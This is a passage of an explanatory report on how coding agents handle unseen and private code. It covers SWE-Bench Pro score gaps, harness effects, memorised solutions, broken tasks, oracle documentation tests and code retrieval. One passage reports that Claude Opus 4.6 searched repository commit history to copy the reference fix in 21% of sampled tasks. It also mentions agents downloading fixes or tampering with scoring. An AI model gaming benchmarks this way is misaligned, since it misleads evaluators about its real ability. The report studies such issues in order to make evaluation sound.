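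m = 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n).

For Claude Opus 4.1, this gives 3.0 points on the public set and 4.5 on the smaller private one. The margin of the gap combines the two:

√(m₁² + m₂²) = √(3.0² + 4.5²) ≈ 5.4.

Opus 4.1's gap of 4.9 points is smaller than its margin, so it may be equally good at both kinds of task. The gaps for Claude Sonnet 4 and both versions of GPT-5 exceed their margins. The gaps in all six rows are in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because every model attempted the same 276 tasks, and those may happen to be hard for all of them.

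Scale AI's launch announcement, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), treats the drop as a critical finding about how poorly models handle novel problems in commercial code. But it also says that models have not been trained on the code in the public tasks, because of its copyleft licences. If so, both sets are equally unseen and the gap needs another explanation. If models did train on the public code, the private code being unseen may well be the cause, but then the licences did not keep the public set out of training data.

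### Turn limits

After the launch, Scale repeated the public runs with up to 250 turns and no cost cap. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 17.6% to 42.7%, and GPT-5 with high reasoning rose from 25.9% to 41.8%. The paper still gives a 50-turn limit for these higher scores, but the *SWE-Bench Pro* project page lists the same 42.7% for Sonnet 4 under the 250-turn limit. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard also lists the capped runs separately.

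The private scores did not change, so they almost certainly come from the original short runs. Deng and colleagues nevertheless compare the new public results with private scores below 20% and attribute the difference to the difficulty of enterprise codebases. Morph, a company that sells access to models and coding tools, makes the same comparison in its overview of the benchmark. It lists Claude Sonnet 4 at 42.7% on public code and 9.1% on private code, a gap of 33.6 points. When both scores come from runs under the launch limits, the gap is 8.5 points. For GPT-5, Morph also compares a public score at high reasoning with a private score that matches the paper's result at medium reasoning.

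Extra turns helped Claude Sonnet 4 so much because it often ran out of context. Deng and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the failed public runs under the tighter limits. Sonnet 4 ended 298 of them without submitting a solution. It had filled its context in 171 of these and was stuck in a loop in 101, typically rereading the same files. An agent probably has to read more in a codebase it does not know, so a tight limit could make private code look harder than it would with more time.

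### The private board in 2026

Morph copied Scale's private leaderboard on 14 September 2026. Its figures for the public leaderboard agree with Scale's own page. Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, led both boards, with 61.5% on the public tasks and 51.5% on the private ones. Four models ran in the same harness, mini-swe-agent, on both sets:

| Model | Public | Private | Gap | 95% margin of the gap |
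|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5 ± 3.1 | 51.5 ± 5.5 | 10.0 | ±6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9 ± 3.6 | 47.1 ± 6.1 | 4.8 | ±7.1 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0 ± 3.6 | 44.7 ± 6.1 | 10.3 | ±7.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1 ± 3.6 | 43.4 ± 6.0 | 15.7 | ±7.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro also appears on both boards (46.1% and 32.2%), but its private run used an older harness. The best private score nearly tripled within a year, from 17.8% to 51.5%. Part of that increase may come from the newer harness and longer runs.

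Claude Opus 4.6's gap is again well within its margin and may be zero. GPT-5.4's is more than twice its margin, so chance in the choice of tasks probably doesn't explain it. The two gaps differ by 10.9 points, with a margin of about 10, which is just enough to suggest that the added difficulty of the private tasks varies by model. GPT-5.4's training may have covered the public projects better than Opus 4.6's did, or the harness may have suited one model better than the other.

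### How much depends on the harness

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, ran the 731 public tasks in Terminus-2, a harness whose only tool is a command line. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5.4 resolved 50.5% of the tasks in Terminus-2 and 54.7% in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. OpenAI had reported 57.7%. The harness made a much larger difference for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, which resolved 38.3% in Terminus-2 and 50.7% in Codex.

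Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in Terminus-2, above the 53.4% that Anthropic had reported. It was 6.2 points ahead of GPT-5.4 in the CAIS test but 7.2 points behind on Scale's public board, although the models and tasks were the same. If the CAIS scores replaced Scale's public scores in the table above, the gap would be 9.6 points for Opus 4.6 and 7.1 for GPT-5.4. These figures mix two harnesses, so they are not better estimates of the true gap, but they do undermine the idea that GPT-5.4 has a special weakness in private code.

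Other models are less sensitive to the choice of harness. Morph reports that a team at imec, a Belgian research institute, tested two models on 64 of the public tasks. Qwen3.8-27B solved between 28 and 33 of them in three harnesses, and GLM-5.3-Flash solved 32 or 33. The README for Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* also describes Claude Sonnet 4.5's results in SWE-Agent and mini-swe-agent as comparable.

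CAIS also removed the full commit history from the benchmark's project folders and blocked GitHub, which could affect the gap. Previously, an agent with a command line could search the history for the later commit and copy the fix, and an agent with internet access could download the corrected file from GitHub. Before CAIS made these changes, one developer had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 exploited the history in 21% of 100 tasks in mini-swe-agent, according to Morph.

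Searching the history would also work on a startup's code, if Scale left the history in those folders. Downloading the fix works only for public projects, so it would raise an agent's public score without changing its private score. The resulting gap would look the same as one caused by difficulty with unseen code. Scale has not published which version of the harness produced the scores on its leaderboards, so the size of this effect is unknown.

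### Eleven projects against eighteen companies

The margins in both tables are calculated as if tasks were independent, but tasks from the same codebase tend to be similarly hard. Each public project contributes about 66 tasks, and each startup about 15. Deng and colleagues found that every model resolved fewer than 10% of the tasks in some public projects, while some models resolved more than 50% in others.

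A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the resolve rates of individual codebases typically lie 15 points above or below the average. Choosing 11 codebases for one set and 18 for the other would then produce differences between the two averages with a margin of

1.96 · 15 · √(1/11 + 1/18) ≈ 11 points,

even if public and private code were equally hard on the whole. Only GPT-5.4's gap in 2026 is larger than that. The 15 points are an assumption, but not an extravagant one given the range that Deng and colleagues report.

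The public tasks are in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Agents generally did better in Python and Go, while their results in JavaScript and TypeScript ranged from almost 0% to over 30%. Many startups build web applications, usually in JavaScript or TypeScript. If the 18 companies did so, language may explain some of the gap between the public and private results. The published breakdowns by language cover only the public set.

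The instructions may also differ. For an open-source project, the people who wrote the requirements could draw on public discussions between users and developers. A small startup may have settled the same questions in conversation and left only a short commit message. Given how far scores fell without any requirements, slightly worse requirements on the private tasks could lower scores by several points.

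Reading the failed private runs would help to settle this. If agents had called functions that do not exist or broken the company's conventions, missing knowledge would be the likely cause. Deng and colleagues analysed only failures on the public set, to avoid leaking the startups' code. On that set, the best model rarely failed because it edited the wrong file, contrary to a common expectation about large codebases. GPT-5 attributed 25 of Claude Opus 4.1's 511 failed submissions to editing the wrong file and 257 to code that was in a suitable place but did not do what the task required.

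Results on the held-out set could help separate some of these causes, because its projects are public, like the 11 in the public set, but its tasks have never been online. If agents did equally well on both sets, they would probably not be relying on remembered tasks. Scale keeps the held-out set for internal checks and does not plan to list its results on the public leaderboards.

### Remembered solutions and faulty tests

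OpenAI created SWE-Bench Verified in August 2024 by having engineers select 500 sound tasks from an earlier collection. On 23 February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on that benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the reasons for the first change. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about each task and find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce reference solutions or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced both for one task when given only the task's ID. OpenAI also examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve reliably, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

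Memory can also help a model pass faulty tests. In one task on the web framework Django, the tests required a new parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 recalled from Django's release notes that a parameter of this name appeared around version 4.1, and it solved the task. A model without that memory could have written good code and still failed. This advantage would produce a gap between public and private scores even if both sets had the same share of faulty tests, because a startup's internal code has no public release notes.

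SWE-Bench Pro seemed better in February. OpenAI's check found some contamination there too, but much less, and no model could recite a complete reference solution. But *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points to a footnote in the April announcement of GPT-5.5 stating that "labs have noted evidence of memorization" on the public tasks. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 has a similar note. The copyleft licences evidently did not prevent contamination of the public set.

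The second withdrawal followed an audit of the 731 public tasks, which OpenAI describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one under a researcher's supervision, and five software engineers reviewed each one separately. The agents' review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%), from which OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. Some tasks had tests that required details missing from the instructions, or instructions that contradicted the tests. Others had tests too weak to reject incomplete solutions.

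One of the contradictions was in a task to write out the entries of a table of contents. The examples in the instructions began with one space, but the hidden tests required two, so an agent that followed the instructions exactly would fail. The Harbor Index, a selection of hard tasks on the Terminal-Bench website, draws on more than 30 benchmarks. Its reviewers found a similar fault in a SWE-Bench Pro task, whose tests checked for log messages in a format that the instructions didn't specify.

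The engineers judged 482 of the public tasks, or 66%, to be sound. The best public score had by then reached 80.3%, so that model must have passed at least 105 broken tasks. Weak tests explain some of these passes, and others may come from lucky guesses, a close reading of the surrounding code, or memory. OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders cannot check how much of the leading models' scores comes from broken tasks. The audit did not cover the startups' tasks, but Scale produced them by the same process, so a similar share of them may well be broken.

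### Near-perfect scores on version 2

On 22 September 2026, Scale released SWE-Bench Pro V2, a checked version of the public set. It has 642 tasks, and the reference solution to each one passes its tests. Agents now work without an internet connection, so they can't download a fix, and their code is graded in a fresh copy of the environment, so they can't tamper with the scoring.

By October, Claude Opus 5 had resolved 99.4% of these tasks, all but about four, according to Scale Labs. Gemini 4 Argon followed with 99.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 99.1%. Opus 5 also resolved 98% of the 51 tasks that Scale selected as especially hard.

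Removing bad tasks cannot explain most of the rise. The set shrank by 89 tasks, and even if Muse Spark 1.1 had failed all of them, its score would have risen only from 61.5% to 70%. Opus 5 is much stronger than the models on the older leaderboards, and it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for its own models. Some tests may also have become fairer. But Opus 5's training data extends to May 2026, eight months after the public tasks appeared, and a model working offline can still use what it learned in training.

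Scale lists no private leaderboard for V2. The latest private scores come from models that several newer ones have overtaken, and subtracting Muse Spark 1.1's 51.5% from Opus 5's 99.4% would compare different models, harnesses and tasks. The gap between public and private scores is therefore unknown for the best current models, and it could have almost disappeared.

### Unpublished code that agents handle well

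A second benchmark shows that agents can have little difficulty with code that was absent from their training data. *IDE-Bench* (Mateega, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 80 tasks written for eight repositories that had never been online. The repositories include a network traffic analyser, a document translator and part of a game engine, in languages from Python to C++. Agents had 17 tools modelled on those in AI code editors and up to 100 steps, and could not read the tests. Each of 15 models attempted every task five times.

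Three of these models also appear on both SWE-Bench Pro boards. The table shows their resolve rates in percent on a single attempt.

| Model | IDE-Bench, unpublished code | SWE-Bench Pro, private | SWE-Bench Pro, public |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.0 | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.8 | 23.4 | 45.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.0 | 18.0 | 43.3 |

Scores differ far more between the two kinds of unpublished code than between public and private tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. IDE-Bench has only 80 tasks, but its margins of error of 8 to 11 points are too small to explain a 60-point gap, and the different harnesses and limits are unlikely to explain it either. The IDE-Bench tasks must be much easier. Mateega and colleagues designed the repositories to simulate production software, but a network traffic analyser built for a benchmark has no ten-year-old workarounds or libraries that few people understand.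 A model has seen many programs like it, much as it had seen pandas before somebody renamed it. For a company whose private code is an ordinary web application, IDE-Bench may be the more relevant benchmark.

Even here, many results depended on small details. On one task in an event-handling service, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro passed 91.7% of the tests in each of five attempts but never resolved the task, while GPT-5.2 resolved it every time. Mateega and colleagues suspect that the failures came from output formats and rare cases rather than the main logic. Repeated attempts helped weaker models most. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, resolved 31.3% of tasks on one attempt and 71.3% in at least one of five.

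### Newer tasks from working companies

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (September 2026) reports a more recent test on private code. Its ten tasks come from production codebases that the firm licensed from companies, including the codebase of an events app with more than 200,000 users. Eight models attempted each task eight times, using their developers' harnesses or comparable ones. Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 33.8%.

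Fable 5.1 had resolved 99.1% of the public V2 tasks in the same harness, Claude Code. New and difficult tasks are evidently enough to halve its score even on public code, so the 60-point difference cannot simply be attributed to private code. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), engineers wrote 100 change requests for 87 open-source projects. Fable 5.1 scored 46.5% on them, and Claude Opus 5.5 led with 67.3%. These tasks are larger than those in SWE-Bench Pro, with a median of 471 changed lines in the reference solution, and Pigott selected them because current models found them hard. The scores include partial credit, so resolve rates would be lower.

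Real-SWE has ten tasks, too few to measure what private code adds to that. Each task accounts for ten points of the score, and repeating it eight times makes the result for that task more reliable but does not show how agents would do on other companies' code. However, its instructions are closer to everyday work than those in SWE-Bench Pro. One task is to fix the tax calculation on a company's invoices. Some businesses on the company's platform set their own tax rate, some use an outside service that calculates the tax for the buyer's address, and some charge no tax. The instructions explain these rules but do not name the functions or files involved, so the agent has to find out from the code how the company records which rule applies to each business.

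## Giving the model exactly the documentation it needs

An agent that gets a company's tax calculation wrong may have missed the relevant code, or found it and misused it. A resolve rate does not distinguish between these failures. *To See is Not to Master* (Zhang et al., March 2026) separates them with a test that requires no searching. For every task, the prompt includes the name, signature and a clear description of each library function that the solution needs. Researchers call this an oracle test because the prompt contains what only a perfect search would find. If the model still fails, poor retrieval cannot be the reason.

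*Code Generation for Unknown Libraries via Reading API Documentations* (2022) already included an oracle setting, which gives the model exactly the documentation it needs. Zan and colleagues also used one, supplying the exact documentation entries for TorchData. The 2026 test uses newer libraries, and most of its tasks combine several functions.

### Two benchmarks built on new libraries

Documentation adds little when a model already knows a library. In *CodeRAG-Bench* (2024), it barely helped strong models on common Python libraries, but on tasks with the 20 least common ones, most search methods raised scores by 20.3% to 40.1%. Zhang and colleagues therefore wanted libraries that their models were unlikely to know, but that were useful in practice, well documented and large enough for tasks that combine several functions. They chose ndonnx, which builds machine-learning models in the ONNX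 format from array operations, and numba-cuda, which runs Python code on Nvidia graphics cards.

| | NdonnxEval | NumbaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Library | ndonnx | numba-cuda |
| Tasks | 169 | 187 |
| APIs in the library | 179 | 725 |
| Average number of APIs a task needs | 4.56 | 6.73 |
| Average number of tests per task | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| First release of the library | June 2024 | June 2024 |
| Version in the benchmark | December 2025 | February 2026 |

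Five experienced programmers studied the documentation and wrote the tasks by hand. They avoided copying the documentation's examples and left out any task that one obvious call or plain Python could solve.

To check that the libraries were unfamiliar, the researchers gave three small models the name of each function and asked for its signature. On ndonnx, no model was right more than 0.22% of the time on a single attempt. On numba-cuda, the best model reached 7.32%, perhaps because many functions there take one simple parameter that is easy to guess. The check covers only signatures, so a model can fail it and still know a lot about programming graphics cards, which public code and textbooks have covered for years.

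### Scores with every specification in the prompt

The table gives pass@1 in percent, first with only the task in the prompt and then with the specifications added.

| Model | NumbaEval, task only | NumbaEval, with specifications | NdonnxEval, task only | NdonnxEval, with specifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 10.59 | 17.97 | 20.36 | 38.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.13 | 13.10 | 15.86 | 30.36 |
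| Llama 3.1 70B | 35.88 | 44.22 | 27.99 | 48.58 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | 29.95 | 39.04 | 27.22 | 37.87 |

Every model improved, but none solved half of the tasks. The improvement was larger on NdonnxEval, and for the two largest models this gap widened with repeated attempts. When Llama 3.1 70B had five tries at each task, the specifications raised its score from 39.34% to 60.29% on NdonnxEval, but only from 59.28% to 62.08% on NumbaEval, where it could already solve most tasks without documentation.

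Zhang and colleagues also examined which functions DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B called in their programs. Giving the models the specifications instead of no documentation cut the share of ndonnx calls that named a nonexistent function from 26.27% to 1.58%, and the share that broke a function's signature from 5.11% to 2.56%. However, the programs contained only 46.87% of the functions in the task's required set, up from 21.12%. On NumbaEval, this share rose from 26.05% to 52.56%. Some tasks may have correct solutions that use other functions, but that is unlikely to explain why about half of the required functions were missing.

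### Two programs that failed

The missing conversion described in the first section comes from a task to multiply every element of an array by a fixed factor. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B wrote:

```python
def apply_gain(x: Array, gain: float):
    return ndonnx.multiply(x, gain)
```

The test supplied ordinary data, so the program stopped with the message that at least one input must be an `ndonnx.Array`. The line `x = ndonnx.asarray(x)` would have converted the data first. The model may have assumed no conversion was needed, because the function's header gives the type of `x` as `Array`. But the prompt listed `asarray` among the functions the task needs, and the program had no other use for it.

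Another task was to divide one array by another, using a fallback value wherever the divisor is zero. The same model's program divided the arrays, tried to mark the zeros in the divisor with `ndonnx.where(y == 0)`, and then called `where` again to insert the fallback value.

In ndonnx, `where(cond, a, b)` takes a condition, the value to use where it is true, and the value to use elsewhere. The first call supplies only the condition, so the program stopped. The second call supplies all three arguments. NumPy's `where` also accepts a condition alone and returns the positions where it is true, so the model may have confused the two libraries. The expression `y == 0` was already the condition it needed. Earlier in this program, the model had converted both inputs with `asarray`, a step it left out of the other program.

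Both error messages state what is wrong, and most failures in the oracle test were of this kind. Zhang and colleagues recorded how many programs ran to the end as well as how many passed. With the specifications, 30.32% of DeepSeek-Coder's programs for NumbaEval ran to the end and 17.97% passed. The share of failed programs that stopped with an error was therefore

(100 − 30.32) / (100 − 17.97) ≈ 85%.

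For the three small models on both benchmarks, this share lies between 77% and 86%.

The rest ran but gave wrong results. *Learning from Execution*, an April 2026 paper that shares two authors with the oracle study, describes such a case. The task was to scale each row of a table so that the row's average equals a given value. The generated program divided by the row's sum instead of its average. Every call was valid, and only a test of the output values exposed the mistake.

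### How far the conclusion reaches

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is using library functions correctly, even when the models can see the specifications. They then train small models on synthetic examples with a method called PriCoder. The conclusion holds for the models they tested, but those models came out in 2024 or earlier and had to answer in one pass without running any code. A human programmer using a new library also forgets conversions and arguments, but corrects them after seeing the error message.

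The test also has no comparison with a familiar library. The same models might have scored well below 100% on equally long tasks in NumPy, and then only the difference between the two scores would be due to unfamiliarity. Dividing by a sum instead of an average is a mistake a model could make in any library.

*Learning from Execution* repeats the oracle test with Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model, and GLM-4-Plus, a large commercial one. With all specifications in the prompt, they scored 51.48% and 56.21% on NdonnxEval, better than any of the four models above but still far from reliable. Documentation barely helped Qwen3-32B on NumbaEval, where it scored 52.94% without it and 53.48% with it. The paper's explanation is that many NumbaEval tasks contain obvious hints about graphics-card programming, which larger models can follow using general knowledge. NdonnxEval is therefore the better test of unfamiliar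 code.

### Learning from error messages

The same paper describes MemCoder, a system that runs each program and keeps notes for later tasks. For every library function, it stores the latest working code that called the function and a short guideline based on past errors. It keeps similar notes on pairs of functions that pass data to each other, and on whole tasks. When a new task arrives, MemCoder adds the matching notes to the documentation the search found, without changing the model's weights.

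The table shows pass@1 in percent. The last two columns use the same imperfect search of the documentation, without and with MemCoder's notes.

| Model and benchmark | Task only | Exact specifications | Retrieved documentation | Retrieved documentation and notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, NdonnxEval | 24.26 | 51.48 | 32.54 | 62.72 |
| GLM-4-Plus, NdonnxEval | 34.91 | 56.21 | 33.14 | 69.23 |
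| Qwen3-32B, NumbaEval | 52.94 | 53.48 | 54.55 | 65.78 |
| GLM-4-Plus, NumbaEval | 52.41 | 56.68 | 54.01 | 66.84 |

In all four rows, the model scored higher with notes from earlier attempts and an imperfect search than with perfect documentation and no notes. With a simpler search method, the notes still raised every score, but the NdonnxEval scores were slightly below those with exact specifications. The notes also fixed the error from `apply_gain`. In a later task, the model without notes passed ordinary data to `greater_equal`, another ndonnx function that expects the library's own arrays. MemCoder had stored a note to convert raw inputs with `asarray` first, and with this note the model's program passed.

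Each of these two models attempted every task once, so a note could help only with later tasks. But the notes came from the benchmark's own tests, and the tasks all concerned one library. A company would need tests that catch wrong results and enough similar work to reuse the notes. For GLM-4-Plus, notes on single functions mattered most. Without them, its score on NdonnxEval with the simpler search fell from 52.66% to 41.42%, while removing either of the other kinds lowered it to 47.34%.

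*ExploraCoder* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of feedback within a single task, imitating the way programmers try out a new library. It splits a problem into small steps and suggests functions for each. At each step, the model writes five short experiments that print details such as the form of the returned object. The system runs all five, keeps one that worked and shows it to the model before the next step. Finally, the model writes the full program with the record of successful experiments in its context.

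ExploraCoder was tested on 100 new TorchData problems, each of which needs 8 to 14 functions. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which had not seen TorchData in training, solved none of them without documentation, 1.12% with retrieved documentation and 16.49% with ExploraCoder. A later version of GPT-4 that knew the library solved 14.62% with ExploraCoder. But when each model had 20 tries at a problem, the later version solved more, 42.20% against 33.32%. ExploraCoder also searches the documentation separately for each step, so not all of the improvement comes from running code.

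Agents working in unfamiliar languages also depend heavily on running code. The agent for the Cangjie language in *Bridging the Knowledge Void* could browse the manual, search it, look up types and run programs. When the researchers removed these tools one at a time, losing the tool for browsing the manual's structure hurt least, while the tools for running and submitting code proved central. In Sharma and colleagues' experiments with esoteric languages, the hidden tests showed only how many cases had passed, so the agents had to get all their detailed feedback from running the interpreter themselves.

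### Agents from 2026

None of the studies with ndonnx and numba-cuda used a model from 2026. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares single answers with agents for two such models, but on programs that create and edit Office documents. GPT-5.5 scored 36.2% when it answered once and 68.8% as an agent in Codex. Claude Opus 4.7 went from 36.6% to 53.0% in Claude Code. As agents, both produced programs that ran in 98–99% of cases. Most of the remaining losses came from details such as exact colours, style names and chart layouts, where mistakes cause no error message. The agents also had more tools and more time, so running code explains only part of the gain.

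The benchmark in *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) comes closer to private code because its libraries did not exist before the test. Strong models wrote 15 kinds of library, such as one for reading command-line options. Three cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash, working as agents, then used the libraries to solve 242 problems. On average, their programs passed between 84.1% and 86.6% of the tests, depending on which model had written the library.

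The agents passed 86.4% of the tests with no library at all, so these figures do not show that they had mastered the libraries. Orlanski and colleagues therefore also compared each program with an expert's solution on four measures of size and complexity. A program twice as large on every measure scored 50, and one no larger than the expert's scored 100. The agents averaged 46.3 without a library, 61.5 with an established public library and 64.5 with new libraries by Claude Opus 5.5. They handled the new libraries at least as well as the established ones, but in 11 of the 15 tasks the new libraries reproduced the established one's design, so the agents could draw on what they already knew, much as with the renamed version of pandas.

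The agents also left many functions unused. In a sample of 180 solutions, the researchers labelled 13,562 lines in which an agent had rebuilt something by hand, and 41% of those lines repeated a function that was in the library but hidden or badly implemented. GPT-5.6 Luna usually searched an established library for names it already expected to find. When the prompt only asked it to use the library and keep the code short, it never opened the library in 24% of attempts. In the wholesaler's code, an agent like this might search for `get_price`, find nothing and write its own price lookup. Its program could pass today's tests and then fail to pick up the next change to `price_on`.

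With an established library, raising Luna's reasoning setting from low to high increased the share of tests it passed from 51.4% to 84.5%. It read two of the library's files at the low setting and 15 at the high one.

### Specifications, source code and examples

The oracle test supplies specifications, but a company could also show a model the library's source code or existing programs that call it. Zhang and colleagues tried both with two small models. In one setting, they added the source code of every required function to the exact specifications. In another, they replaced the specifications with four solved tasks similar to the new one, taken from the examples they had generated for PriCoder. Scores are pass@1 in percent.

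| Model and benchmark | Task only | Exact specifications | Specifications and source code | Four solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, NdonnxEval | 23.37 | 52.60 | 53.31 | 41.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, NdonnxEval | 15.86 | 30.36 | 29.76 | 22.13 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, NumbaEval | 16.04 | 24.97 | 5.08 | 30.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, NumbaEval | 8.13 | 13.10 | 5.13 | 17.17 |

Giving the models the source code made almost no difference for ndonnx and hurt for numba-cuda, where both models did worse than with no documentation. A function's source shows how it works, which callers often don't need to know. The source of `price_on` might be full of database queries and caching without showing which market's calendar an order needs. Small models may also lose track of the task in a long prompt, or start to imitate the library's internal style. Current agents read source code selectively,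 so these results are a reason not to paste in everything, but not a reason to avoid source code altogether.

The specifications had an advantage over the examples because they covered exactly the functions each task needed. A search picked the examples by similarity, so they could easily lack one of those functions. Even so, the examples did better on NumbaEval, especially at preventing errors. With examples, 53.10% of Qwen2.5-Coder's programs ran to the end, compared with 35.78% with specifications. On NdonnxEval, the specifications did better.

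In work on whole languages, examples had a small advantage over documentation. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and two Qwen models on short problems in the new languages Gleam and MoonBit. The models were given either five similar functions from public projects or summaries of relevant passages from the manual. Examples gave the higher score in 15 of 24 comparisons and cut syntax errors by 15.36%, compared with 8.94% for documentation. The summaries may have left out code from the manual, which would put documentation at a disadvantage.

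*When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of removing one part of the documentation at a time, using 1,017 functions from four less common Python libraries (Polars, Ibis, GeoPandas and Ivy). Each task was to complete a short program with one call that produces a given output. With five retrieved documentation entries, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 66% to 82% of the tasks, depending on the library. Without the code examples in those entries, it solved 22% to 39%. Removing the descriptions changed little, and removing the parameter lists helped slightly.

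Examples are less valuable than these numbers suggest. The researchers built each task from an example in the documentation and left that example in place, so the correct entry contained the answer. Examples also made the entry much easier to find. When the researchers gave the model the correct entry directly, removing the example lowered its score from 79–90% to 56–84%.

### What an example adds to a signature

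A signature lists what a function accepts, but not where a caller gets it. A short example can show both:

```python
x = ndonnx.asarray([1.0, 2.0, 3.0])
scaled = ndonnx.multiply(x, 0.5)
```

These two lines show that data must be converted first, which function converts it, and that the second input can remain an ordinary number. The specification of `multiply` contains the rule behind this, but a model has to pick out the rule, determine that it applies and turn it into a line of code. The example is already code, so a model that predicts each piece of text from what came before can continue the pattern directly.

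Similarly, one existing caller of `price_on` would show which market's calendar supplies the trading day and which date to look up, since the signature includes neither.

The same tendency to continue a pattern causes errors when the example differs from the task. Chen and colleagues tested this on 133 functions in Ivy, whose documentation often has several examples per function. They gave the model the correct entry, but with an example whose result differed from the one the task required. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

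| Model | No documentation | Full entry with a different example | Entry without the example | Only the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 55.6 | 83.5 | 84.2 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.6 | 79.0 | 82.7 | 74.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 40.6 | 69.2 | 79.7 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 44.4 | 66.2 | 78.2 | 62.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 57.9 | 85.0 | 83.5 | 74.4 |

Even a mismatched example on its own was much better than nothing. But when the models also had the description and parameter list, the example lowered the scores of the first four, and the two weakest of them lost more than ten points. They often copied details that did not fit the task. Only the last model, which reasons before it answers, did slightly better with the example. Ivy imitates popular machine-learning libraries, so a description alone may be more useful there than for an internal library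 with an unusual design.

One task required calling `conv1d_transpose` with the option `'SAME'`. The function's documentation explained the parameters, but its only example used `'VALID'`, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B copied that. After the researchers added four more examples, two with each option, the model chose correctly. It also stopped passing another argument by name, which the function does not allow and the description had already ruled out.

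A single example doesn't show which of its details a programmer may change. If the only caller of `price_on` in the prompt prices an order from the wholesaler's home market, a model could treat the home calendar as a fixed part of the call. A second caller that prices a foreign order would show that the calendar changes with the market.

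## Retrieval over proprietary code at WeChat and ServiceNow

A developer who knows the `pricing` library can paste two suitable callers of `price_on` into a prompt. In a codebase with thousands of files, software usually has to find such examples, often while the developer is still typing. Two companies published tests of this kind of retrieval on their own code in 2025. Tencent measured how much retrieval improved completions for the code of WeChat, its messaging app with more than a billion users. ServiceNow, which sells software for running business processes, tested whether a search can predict the internal function a developer needs before its name appears in the code.

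### From source files to a prompt

A retrieval system splits the source files into chunks and indexes them in advance. When a developer stops in the middle of a function, the system turns the unfinished code into a query, ranks the chunks by how well they match it, and adds the best ones to the prompt. The model then writes the next lines from that prompt. Some systems repeat the cycle, using the model's first draft as a better query. *Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 152 papers, describes this and many other variations.

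*How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?* (Wu, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2026) found that whole functions did worst of the chunking methods it compared. Four small models had to complete calls to other parts of public Python projects. Their completions matched the original exactly 34.13% of the time without retrieval, 42.27% with whole functions as chunks, and 46.23% with fixed-size windows that ignore the structure of the code. Function chunks leave out code outside functions, such as constants. They are also short, so ten of them often left part of the available space empty.

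Wu and colleagues also tested limits of 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens on the retrieved code. The largest limit raised the exact-match score by up to 4.2 points over the smallest, and most of the gain came from the first doubling.

An index also goes out of date whenever somebody changes the code. *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion* (2026) tested the effect on 17 small cases in which the search returned only an old version of the relevant code. A Qwen model used outdated helper functions in 15 cases, and GPT-4.1 mini did so in 13. Without retrieval, neither model used an outdated helper, although each solved only one case.

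### BM25 on two short functions

Lexical search compares words. Its most common method, BM25, favours chunks that contain many of the query's words and gives rare words more weight than common ones. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Deep Dive into Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Code Completion*, the WeChat study, give this formula for the score of a function f:

score(q, f) = Σ IDF(t) · tf · (k + 1) / (tf + k · (1 − b + b · L / A))

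IDF(t) = ln((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

The sum runs over the words t in the query q. N is the number of functions in the codebase, and n is the number that contain t. tf is the number of times t occurs in f, L is the length of f in words, and A is the average function length. The constant k limits how much repetition adds to the score, and b controls the correction for length. Common values are k = 1.2 and b = 0.75.

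Suppose a developer at the wholesaler has just written this line:

```python
day = calendar.trade_day(order.placed_at)
```

The codebase has 1,000 functions with an average length of 15 words. Two of them are:

```python
def quote(basket, calendar):
    day = calendar.trade_day(basket.placed_at)
    return pricing.price_on(basket.item, day)

def late_fee(order, day):
    return order.fee * order.days_late(day)
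```

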